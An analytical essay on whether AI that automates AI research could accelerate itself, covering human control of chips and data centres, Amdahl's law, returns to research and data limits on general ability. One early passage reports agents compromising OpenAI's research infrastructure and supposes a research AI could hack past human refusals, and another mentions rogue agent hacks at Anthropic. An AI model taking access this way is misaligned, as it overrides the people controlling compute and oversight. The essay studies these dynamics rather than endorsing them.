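Winning over someone who doesn't want to help is much harder. Residents may oppose a data centre because they fear higher electricity bills, and explaining the training method better won't change their minds. The developer may have to make concessions and earn their trust. Human AI researchers rarely do this, because their companies employ executives, lawyers and lobbyists for it. The developer of a narrow research system could keep employing those people.

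People would still have to provide several things:

- chips for experiments, which managers divide among competing projects and can take back
- access to code, model weights and computer clusters
- money from customers or investors
- electricity connections and building permits
- knowledge from outside experts, such as chip engineers who never wrote their methods down

The software loop needs to keep its chips and access, but it doesn't need new building permits, and at first it may not need new money.

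A system might also take access without asking. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, though its staff then cut off the access. Finding weaknesses in computer systems uses coding skills that an AI that does AI research already has, so even a narrow system might get around some refusals without persuading anyone.

### When people withheld chips and access

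On 20 July, OpenAI shut down its container service, which gives models closed-off places to run code during training. The company later restored it with tighter restrictions. In the meantime, compute fell sharply for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise tasks and learn from their scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company described great cost and delays to its research.

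A later restriction had less effect on total compute. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on the model to more secure systems. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent. The number allocated to other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that total compute for the training OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 per cent.

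OpenAI concludes that compute blocked from one use will move to another. This is probably true of the chips, but work on weaker models may contribute less to progress, so research may have slowed even if the chips stayed in use. The July shutdown had a larger effect because many projects relied on the same service.

Anthropic also held back its own research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July. In November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay that no incident had prompted. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's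 weights better and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions).

Smaller research projects continued and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Anthropic withheld labour as well as compute. It moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

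Outsiders cannot check the length of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. It also notes that Anthropic's share filing of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the author believes some delay took place.

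Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This closeness also limits what one company can achieve by refusing, since its rivals can carry on. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the US lead over China, so he thinks it would probably require international agreement.

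Anthropic's other new rule would affect the software loop more directly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. The wait would add about 15 per cent to a loop that takes three months, and nearly 50 per cent if better AI cut the loop to one month. So if the company keeps to the rule, the delay will slow research by a larger proportion as research gets faster.

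### When people refused new data centres

Opposition to data centres affects future chips more than those already running. At least $260 billion of planned US data centres were cancelled in 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of that between July and September, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Heatmap puts the largest technology companies' expected spending on data centres and AI that year at more than $800 billion.

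The totals are uncertain. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites the firm Relae's estimate of $64 billion for the third quarter, about half of Heatmap's figure. Relae counted 16 cancelled projects, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap considers its own total too low, since only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned cost. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, but includes delays as well as cancellations.

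About half of the data centre projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, even though large developers can afford professional lobbyists. Skilled persuasion might still have saved some of them. Some refusals are also becoming law. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Those states have 41 per cent of the country's planned data centre capacity.

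The refusals have not yet stopped the growth in compute. Cleanview's satellite images show 58 gigawatts of US capacity under construction, compared with 65 gigawatts already operating. Developers started 28 per cent less capacity in the third quarter than in the record second quarter, but October was the second-busiest month so far. Most of the promised pauses would affect only projects that have not started. If the pauses last, they would slow the supply of chips in later years, but a software loop could continue on the chips already installed.

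### Paying for the chips

Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable AI earns more income, which buys more chips and data to make AI more capable still. The income can be a whole country's output or one company's revenue. They think the loop is clearly under way within single companies, even without much effect on the wider economy.

Grouping the terms of their model gives this condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

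F + (m × G) > 1

F is the strength of the loop in which better algorithms lead to AI that finds still better ones. Income rises by m per cent when AI's abilities rise by 1 per cent, and G measures how much the extra chips and data speed up progress. Growth in chips does not count as outside help here, because AI's own earnings pay for it.

Suppose F is 0.7 and G is 0.6. If AI earns nothing extra as it improves, m is 0 and the total is 0.7, so progress fizzles out. If income rises in proportion to ability, m is 1 and the total is 1.3, so progress accelerates. If an AI has no economic value, only F contributes to the total.

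Under the model's assumptions, chips and data grow in step with income. Cancelled data centres weaken that link, because even a rich company cannot run chips it has nowhere to install.

A research system that was useless for anything else would have an m close to zero. Its developer might earn something by licensing its algorithms to other companies, but most customers want help with their own work. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, but that money comes from selling general models, so it does not show that a narrow research system could pay for itself.

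However, the developer could support the system with its other products. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year running a chatbot, and the research system finds a way to halve that cost. The company could spend the $5 billion it saves on research, or give half of the chatbot's chips to the research system. It would need no new customers, investors or building permits. But it could not repeat this for long, because each further halving would free only half as many chips as the one before.

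Investors are the other main source of money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors can pay for years of research before it earns anything, but they generally expect it to lead to a product eventually. They would eventually stop supporting a research system that only ever produced better research systems.

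Income matters less over a few months than over several years. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect those loops to be slower. If the software loop were strong enough to produce years of progress in months, the research could be finished before the company needed to raise more money.

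## Could the speed-up last if some tasks and the supply of chips stayed fixed?

Without new data centres, a software loop has to be strong enough to keep going on the chips a company already has. It could slow because people will still do some of the work, good ideas may become scarcer, and experiments will compete for the same chips. Current estimates suggest the loop is too weak to keep accelerating, but the shortfall is small compared with the errors in the estimates.

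### Tasks left to people

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI learns to do 90 hours of that work 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.9 hours, but people still need 10 hours for the rest. The project therefore takes 10.9 hours, so research goes about 9 times as fast.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let a share s of it run k times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − s, and the faster part takes s/k. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

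speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work AI does (s) | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people still do a tenth of the work, AI cannot make the whole project more than ten times as fast. As AI gets faster, it soon helps more to give it new tasks than to speed up the ones it already does. An AI that does 99 per cent of the work at 10 times human speed speeds up the whole project as much as one that does 90 per cent at 100 times human speed.

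The formula assumes that the steps follow one another, that the human part takes as long as before, and that AI's share of the work stays fixed. The human part could take less time if people checked only a sample of the results, or more if there were more results to check. Over several years, changes in AI's share would matter most. If the human share fell from 10 per cent of the work to 1 per cent, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 100 times.

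Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in which automation spreads fast enough to overcome these bottlenecks, provided it covers both software and hardware research. But they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

### Replacing one input with another

Amdahl's law fixes how well extra AI work can make up for scarce human work. Economists let this vary and measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarce one sets a ceiling on output, whereas if σ is above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

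Suppose AI work and human work matter equally at the start. The amount of AI work then grows while human work stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 100 times the AI work | Output with 10,000 times the AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

The row for σ = 0.5 matches Amdahl's law for a job split equally between AI and people. A modest change in σ therefore determines whether output doubles or increases a hundredfold.

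The economist Benjamin Jones applies this to research of all kinds. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields that imply a σ of about 0.5 in the median field. Those estimates come from how members of research teams combine their work, so AI may not fit the same pattern. He also points out that computers can now do statistical calculations in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of economics has not advanced nearly as fast.

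In one of his examples, a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, which then become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. With σ at 0.5, this alone makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the money it saves on more people, which multiplies the speed by 1.5 again, making research 2.25 times as fast overall.

The gains are much larger if AI takes over human tasks as well. In the same example, infinitely capable AI would make progress 4 times as fast if it took over a quarter of those tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90 per cent. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and smaller ones in fields that depend on experiments, such as particle physics. AI research resembles both, since it produces software but its ideas need testing on expensive chips.

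### When ideas get harder to find

Jones's figures describe how fast research would go just after AI improved. Whether research stayed that fast, or sped up further, depends on how quickly the easy discoveries run out.

Economists measure the returns to research effort with a number, r. If a field doubles its research effort, the efficiency of its methods eventually rises by a factor of 2^r. Efficiency quadruples if r is 2, but rises by only about 40 per cent if r is 0.5.

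To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose AI does all the research and finds methods that double efficiency. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling is harder to find:

- If r is 0.5, keeping up the pace takes 4 times as many researchers. The laboratory has only twice as many, so progress slows.
- If r is 1, keeping up the pace takes exactly twice as many, and progress continues at the same rate.
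- If r is 2, it takes only 1.4 times as many, so progress speeds up.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals were wide, with the widest running from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lay entirely above 1.

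Ho and Whitfill used the growth in each field's published papers as a measure of research effort and compared it with an average rate of efficiency gains. Both measures are crude. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which help signals pass through deep networks and came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including this outside work would raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies.

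They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Each year, compute grew about 3.7-fold, staff about 2.3-fold and efficiency roughly threefold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated what the higher estimates would mean after full automation. They used a standard model in which the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to

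E^λ / A^β

Here E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is the ratio λ/β. Once AI does all the work, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β).

Ho and Whitfill's estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three fields, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, the second takes 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

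This assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress. It also depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Ho and Whitfill themselves call this unrealistic, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged but lengthen the wait for a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 32, so even a precise value of r would not be enough to predict the timing.

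However, the calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the immediate jump in progress that would probably come from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. The estimates come from years when companies were buying far more chips, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from compute, in which case r would be lower if the supply of chips were fixed. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training stage. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more researchers, even though many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

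The model was also built for economies that grow by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### Sharing the chips

AIs that do research would be plentiful long before experiments were. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day. That equals the daily work of about 20 million researchers, though they allow that the figure could be ten times too high or too low.

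The AI researchers would have to share the company's chips. Suppose 2,000 people now share 200,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. Two million AI researchers would have a tenth of a chip each, even if running them took no chips away from experiments. They could still make progress if careful thought could replace most experiments, or if small experiments were informative enough.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the mix of chips and staff changed as the price of compute fell relative to wages.

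They obtained opposite answers from the same data:

| What labour has to replace | Estimated σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | Labour can readily replace compute |
| Experiments close to the size of leading models | −0.10 | Labour can hardly replace experiments at all |

An elasticity below zero is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

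The answers differ because leading models grew quickly. Each calculation became much cheaper, and companies bought far more compute per employee, as they would if compute could substitute for staff. But a near-full-size experiment needed so many more calculations that its price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they could not get by with more staff and fewer large experiments.

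If labour can replace compute, a software loop can keep accelerating as long as r is above 1. If it can't, adding AI researchers soon achieves nothing. Progress could then accelerate only if earlier discoveries made later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The data cannot settle which answer is right. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. By contrast, Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. An error of the same factor every year would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change over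 time in the ratio of research to training compute could badly distort them, especially the estimate based on large experiments.

Whether the speed-up could last depends much on how small an experiment can be and still show what will work in a large model. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the compute for one full-size experiment is enough for a thousand tests. Researchers already predict some results this way. If AI improved these predictions, researchers could learn more with the same chips, so better research judgement would partly relieve the shortage. Better training methods alone would not, because although they reduce the compute an experiment needs, they also let the company train a more powerful model with the same chips, and an experiment near that model's scale takes as many chips as before.

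Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this inside AI companies by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### A loop that slows can still go far

The case where σ is 1 lies between Whitfill and Wu's two answers. Extra labour always helps, but r is multiplied by labour's share of the research effort. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, which cuts r to a third. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, all below the threshold. Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, would instead reduce the original estimates to between 0.66 and 1.05.

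An r below 1 means that progress eventually slows, but it could be very fast first. With Chan and colleagues' figures, but with the effect of labour reduced to a third, each doubling of efficiency takes about 46 per cent longer than the last. If full automation also gives the company 140 times as much research labour, research in this case starts out ten times as fast.

The first doubling would take about two weeks instead of 4.5 months. Each of the next six would take longer than the one before, but still less than 4.5 months. Efficiency would rise 128-fold in about 13 months, compared with more than two and a half years at today's pace. So a company could make this much progress even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself. But this burst would not happen if the research needs experiments at close to full size.

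### Methods that need large models

Some methods help much more in large models than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the 2025 paper in which Gundlach and colleagues estimated faster gains for large models, traces much of the difference to these methods. The main example is the transformer. Its advantage over the networks it replaced grows as models get larger, according to the summary of the finding in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

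This matters if the supply of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which ability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T stays at 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to use the better methods.

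The real relationship is less severe. Past research may also be a poor guide to research with a fixed number of chips. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had reason to look for methods that suit large models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

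Anthropic's recent models show that capabilities can grow a lot without enormous training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He discloses that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, and that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

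He also compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on a general index of capabilities were 130, 133 and 140, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan attributes the gains to reinforcement learning, which he says can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so not all of the improvement came from better methods.

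Pretraining has also improved. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The models' loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The trend alone cannot show how much of the acceleration came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

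Kaplan's account is good evidence that models can improve quickly without larger and larger final training runs. It is weaker evidence that research could continue at this pace on a fixed supply of chips, because finding the new methods took experiments, which also use chips. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Waiting for training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more, no matter how quickly AI designs it. If the design work also takes three months, doing it instantly would only double the number of models a company can produce in a year.

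Toby Ord examines this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the "generation time" and shows that ability cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. This limit is absent from many economic models because they treat improvement as continuous.

Ability can still grow very fast if each generation takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles ability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. After a year, ability is 1,024 times as high. The fixed delay prevents ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it still allows years of progress within months.

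Companies can also shorten the delay by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods so that a new model reaches a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available evidence into a rough test. By their condition, acceleration sustains itself if three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

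return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and total research inputs each seemed to triple every year. This return covers all research inputs, including chips for experiments, unlike an r that counts only labour.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Past models suggest a response of capability to efficiency of about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. The response of research effort to capability is unknown, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

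1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To sustain the speed-up, each additional point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. That would raise efficiency by about 15 per cent, which would add roughly one more point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, one point of progress leads to about 0.56 of a point more, which leads to another 0.32, and so on, until the total levels off at about 2.3 points.

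The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average. Staff estimated the fourfold gain themselves, and their estimate refers to Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also measures what people produce, while research effort includes compute. If labour has a weight of 0.55, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by about 5 per cent per point. If the weight is one-third, the increase is about 3 per cent per point.

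But the recent gain per point can be higher than the average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

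### How later estimates change the threshold

The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. The estimate that efficiency triples every year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining that used data from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from December 2025, puts the gain at about sixfold a year. The table shows how the threshold would change if research inputs still tripled every year and capability still responded to efficiency in the same way.

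| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.63 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |
| 16 times | 2.52 | 6% |

With Epoch AI's estimate, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, the figure Cunningham and colleagues calculated from the staff survey. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times, which would lower the threshold further. But a commenter objected that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily reach the same ability with much less compute.

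Kaplan's disclosure also suggests faster efficiency gains. If Anthropic used less compute than outsiders assumed, its methods must have been better than they assumed.

Research inputs may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency and research inputs both grew sixfold a year, the return would be back at 1 and the threshold at 15 per cent.

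The method works best when efficiency grows at a steady rate. That assumption is now harder to defend, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The test also leaves out gains from making AI researchers cheaper to run, which would strengthen the loop. METR's trials on NanoGPT suggest this effect is weak so far, because agents given larger budgets soon stopped finding improvements.

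For the models of early 2026, most combinations of these figures leave the loop short of the threshold once labour's share is included. AP reported from METR's study that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. This points to a stronger loop, but does not show that the acceleration would continue with a fixed supply of chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that does not cover the compute used for experiments.

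In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how well it covered the supply of chips for experiments.

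## Would faster AI research make AI better at everything else?

If the feedback loop became strong enough to sustain itself, algorithms would improve faster and faster. The resulting models might be excellent at AI research but only slightly better than today's models at nursing or law. How far the gains spread depends on how much other work has in common with AI research, and on whether AI can get the data it needs to learn that work.

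### Two kinds of ability

Cunningham and colleagues examine this question with a model that splits an AI's ability into narrow and broad capability. Narrow capability helps find better algorithms, and broad capability raises economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but in this version of the model, broad capability has no effect on research.

In this version of the model, whether algorithmic progress keeps accelerating therefore doesn't depend on AI's broad capability. An AI that never got better at medicine could still find better training methods at an ever faster rate. It would bring in little extra money for chips, but this version leaves out chips.

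Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. With a low but constant pass-through of 0.2, broad capability grows only a fifth as fast as efficiency, but its growth still speeds up whenever efficiency growth does. If the pass-through shrinks as algorithms improve, however, broad capability may not accelerate.

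Cunningham and colleagues capture this with a "superelasticity", the percentage change in the pass-through itself when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Broad capability accelerates if

strength of the research loop + superelasticity > 1

Algorithmic progress accelerates if the strength of the research loop is above 1. If the superelasticity is zero, broad capability then accelerates too. But if the loop has a strength of 1.3 and the superelasticity is −0.5, they add up to only 0.8, so algorithmic progress speeds up while growth in broad capability slows down.

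### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose broad ability, B, depends on algorithmic efficiency, A, and on the supply of data from real work, D, such as records of how nurses treat patients:

1/B = 1/A + 1/D

Let D stay at 10 while A rises. The table compares this with a case where B simply rises in proportion to A.

| A | B when D = 10 | Pass-through when D = 10 | B in proportion to A |
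|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

With limited data, making algorithms 1,000 times as efficient raises broad ability only elevenfold, and the last tenfold gain in efficiency adds almost nothing. In the proportional case, each 1% gain in efficiency raises broad ability by 1%, no matter how efficient the algorithms already are.

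If the research loop has a strength of 1.3, the growth rate of A doubles with every tenfold rise in A. With limited data, growth in B also speeds up, but only until A reaches about 4.3. By the time A is 1,000, algorithms are improving about eight times as fast as at the start, but broad ability is growing less than a tenth as fast.

More data (D) would raise the ceiling on broad ability (B). If D doubled to 20 when A was 1,000, B would rise from 9.9 to 19.6, so from then on broad ability would grow about as fast as companies could collect data. A method that let AI learn twice as much from each record would have the same effect as doubling D. But if nobody had recorded the work, D would be zero, and better learning methods would not help.

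Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity for AI's overall ability is close to zero. Each doubling of training compute has added about the same number of points to Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, across many orders of magnitude of compute. This is weak evidence about nursing or management, because the index covers only work that benchmarks can test. Developers also trained on far more data over the same years, so the trend doesn't show what happens when algorithms improve and data stays fixed.

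### Why the gains might stay narrow

AI research gives unusually quick feedback. An agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improved. Chan and colleagues expect advances in fields such as biology to rely more on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. They also cite a projection that from 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have reduced their need for such data by having models attempt problems and learn from the successful attempts. This method works only if there is a way to check which attempts succeeded.

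Checking an AI's work is harder in many other fields. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes slower progress in healthcare and the use of business software, where a reviewer has to check every step, apply safety rules and judge questions with no single right answer. That takes either costly human experts or a complicated system of AI judges.

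*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) searches 22 fields for closed loops, in which AI systems improve themselves. It finds 55, concentrated in fields where work is easy to check rather than those where models are most capable. Eight fields had no loops before August 2026, and none of the 33 loops added that month was in those fields. In every field, models scored 35 to 83 points lower on doing the work than on recalling facts about it.

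Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, argues that this gap exists because models become good at what they can practise, and AI companies lack the data to let them practise most jobs. Programmers have left a vast amount of their actual work online as code. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice rather than examples of the work itself, which makes those jobs harder to learn.

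Reed doesn't think simulations can replace real-world feedback. A company learns whether customers want a new product when they buy it or ignore it, and no simulator has that information beforehand. Even in coding, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass one popular benchmark's automatic grader. An isolated AI might therefore keep raising its test scores without getting better at the work.

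Reed's argument is most persuasive for work such as running a company or winning an election, where success depends on what other people choose. It is less persuasive for bookkeeping, which leaves detailed digital records that an AI company could buy. Reed describes his claim about missing data as partly a guess.

### How a narrow system could build a general one

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that a training method can generalise well even when the networks it trains do not. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, used the same training method to master both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it now also handles images and sound. A narrow research system could likewise discover a method for training AI to do almost any job, even if the system couldn't do those jobs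 itself.

AI research would have to find a method that learns from much less data than today's methods need. Transformer's news article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, Forethought thinks companies could gather the data for most jobs in a few months.

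An AI research system might have to develop methods for learning new ideas from a few examples for its own use. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If AI invents a replacement, people won't have written about it, and a few AI-written papers won't teach it well to a model that needs thousands of examples. Forethought calls this problem a "paradigm tax". Learning from fewer examples is one way to reduce it, and would also help AI do jobs that have little data.

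Forethought expects the paradigm tax to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months without the tax. If the tax makes each take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, and each is still quicker than the one before. This works only if the percentage increase stays about the same. If each new method were harder to learn than the last, the acceleration could disappear.

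Reed doubts that isolated AI researchers could recognise a good general learning method, because they wouldn't have varied enough problems to test it on. Forethought expects them to have at least some real-world tasks. Tom Davidson of Forethought also argues, in the Transformer article, that an AI that can quickly learn law, the video game *Pokémon* and how to predict drug discoveries has probably mastered learning itself. A laboratory could check whether a learning method is general by developing it on some digital jobs and testing it on others. Success would be good evidence that the method works for office work, but weaker evidence that it works for nursing.

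Like Reed, Forethought thinks that AI's ability in fields far from AI research may rise much more slowly while that research is speeding up. But Forethought expects the rest of the economy to catch up soon afterwards, whereas Reed expects a long and expensive process of putting AI to work in one industry after another.

### What training on mathematics and code does for other work

Several experiments with reinforcement learning test a more direct kind of transfer, in which practice at one task makes a model better at another.

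Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before this training. Models given this training in mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11 percentage points on mathematics tests and 6 on coding tests, but lost 0.3 points on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. The team then trained copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics also improved the model's coding, but lowered its scores on the knowledge-based tests.

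Some of these scores are hard to interpret. Before it was trained on finance, one model scored only 3 per cent on a medical test where guessing among the three possible answers would score about a third. It was probably failing to give its answers in the expected format, so the score is weak evidence of how much medicine it knew.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found wider benefits with a larger model of 14 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, its average score on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, rose from 46 to 53 per cent. When the team instead trained it to imitate another model's worked solutions, the average fell to 29 per cent or lower. The training method may therefore matter as much as the subject.

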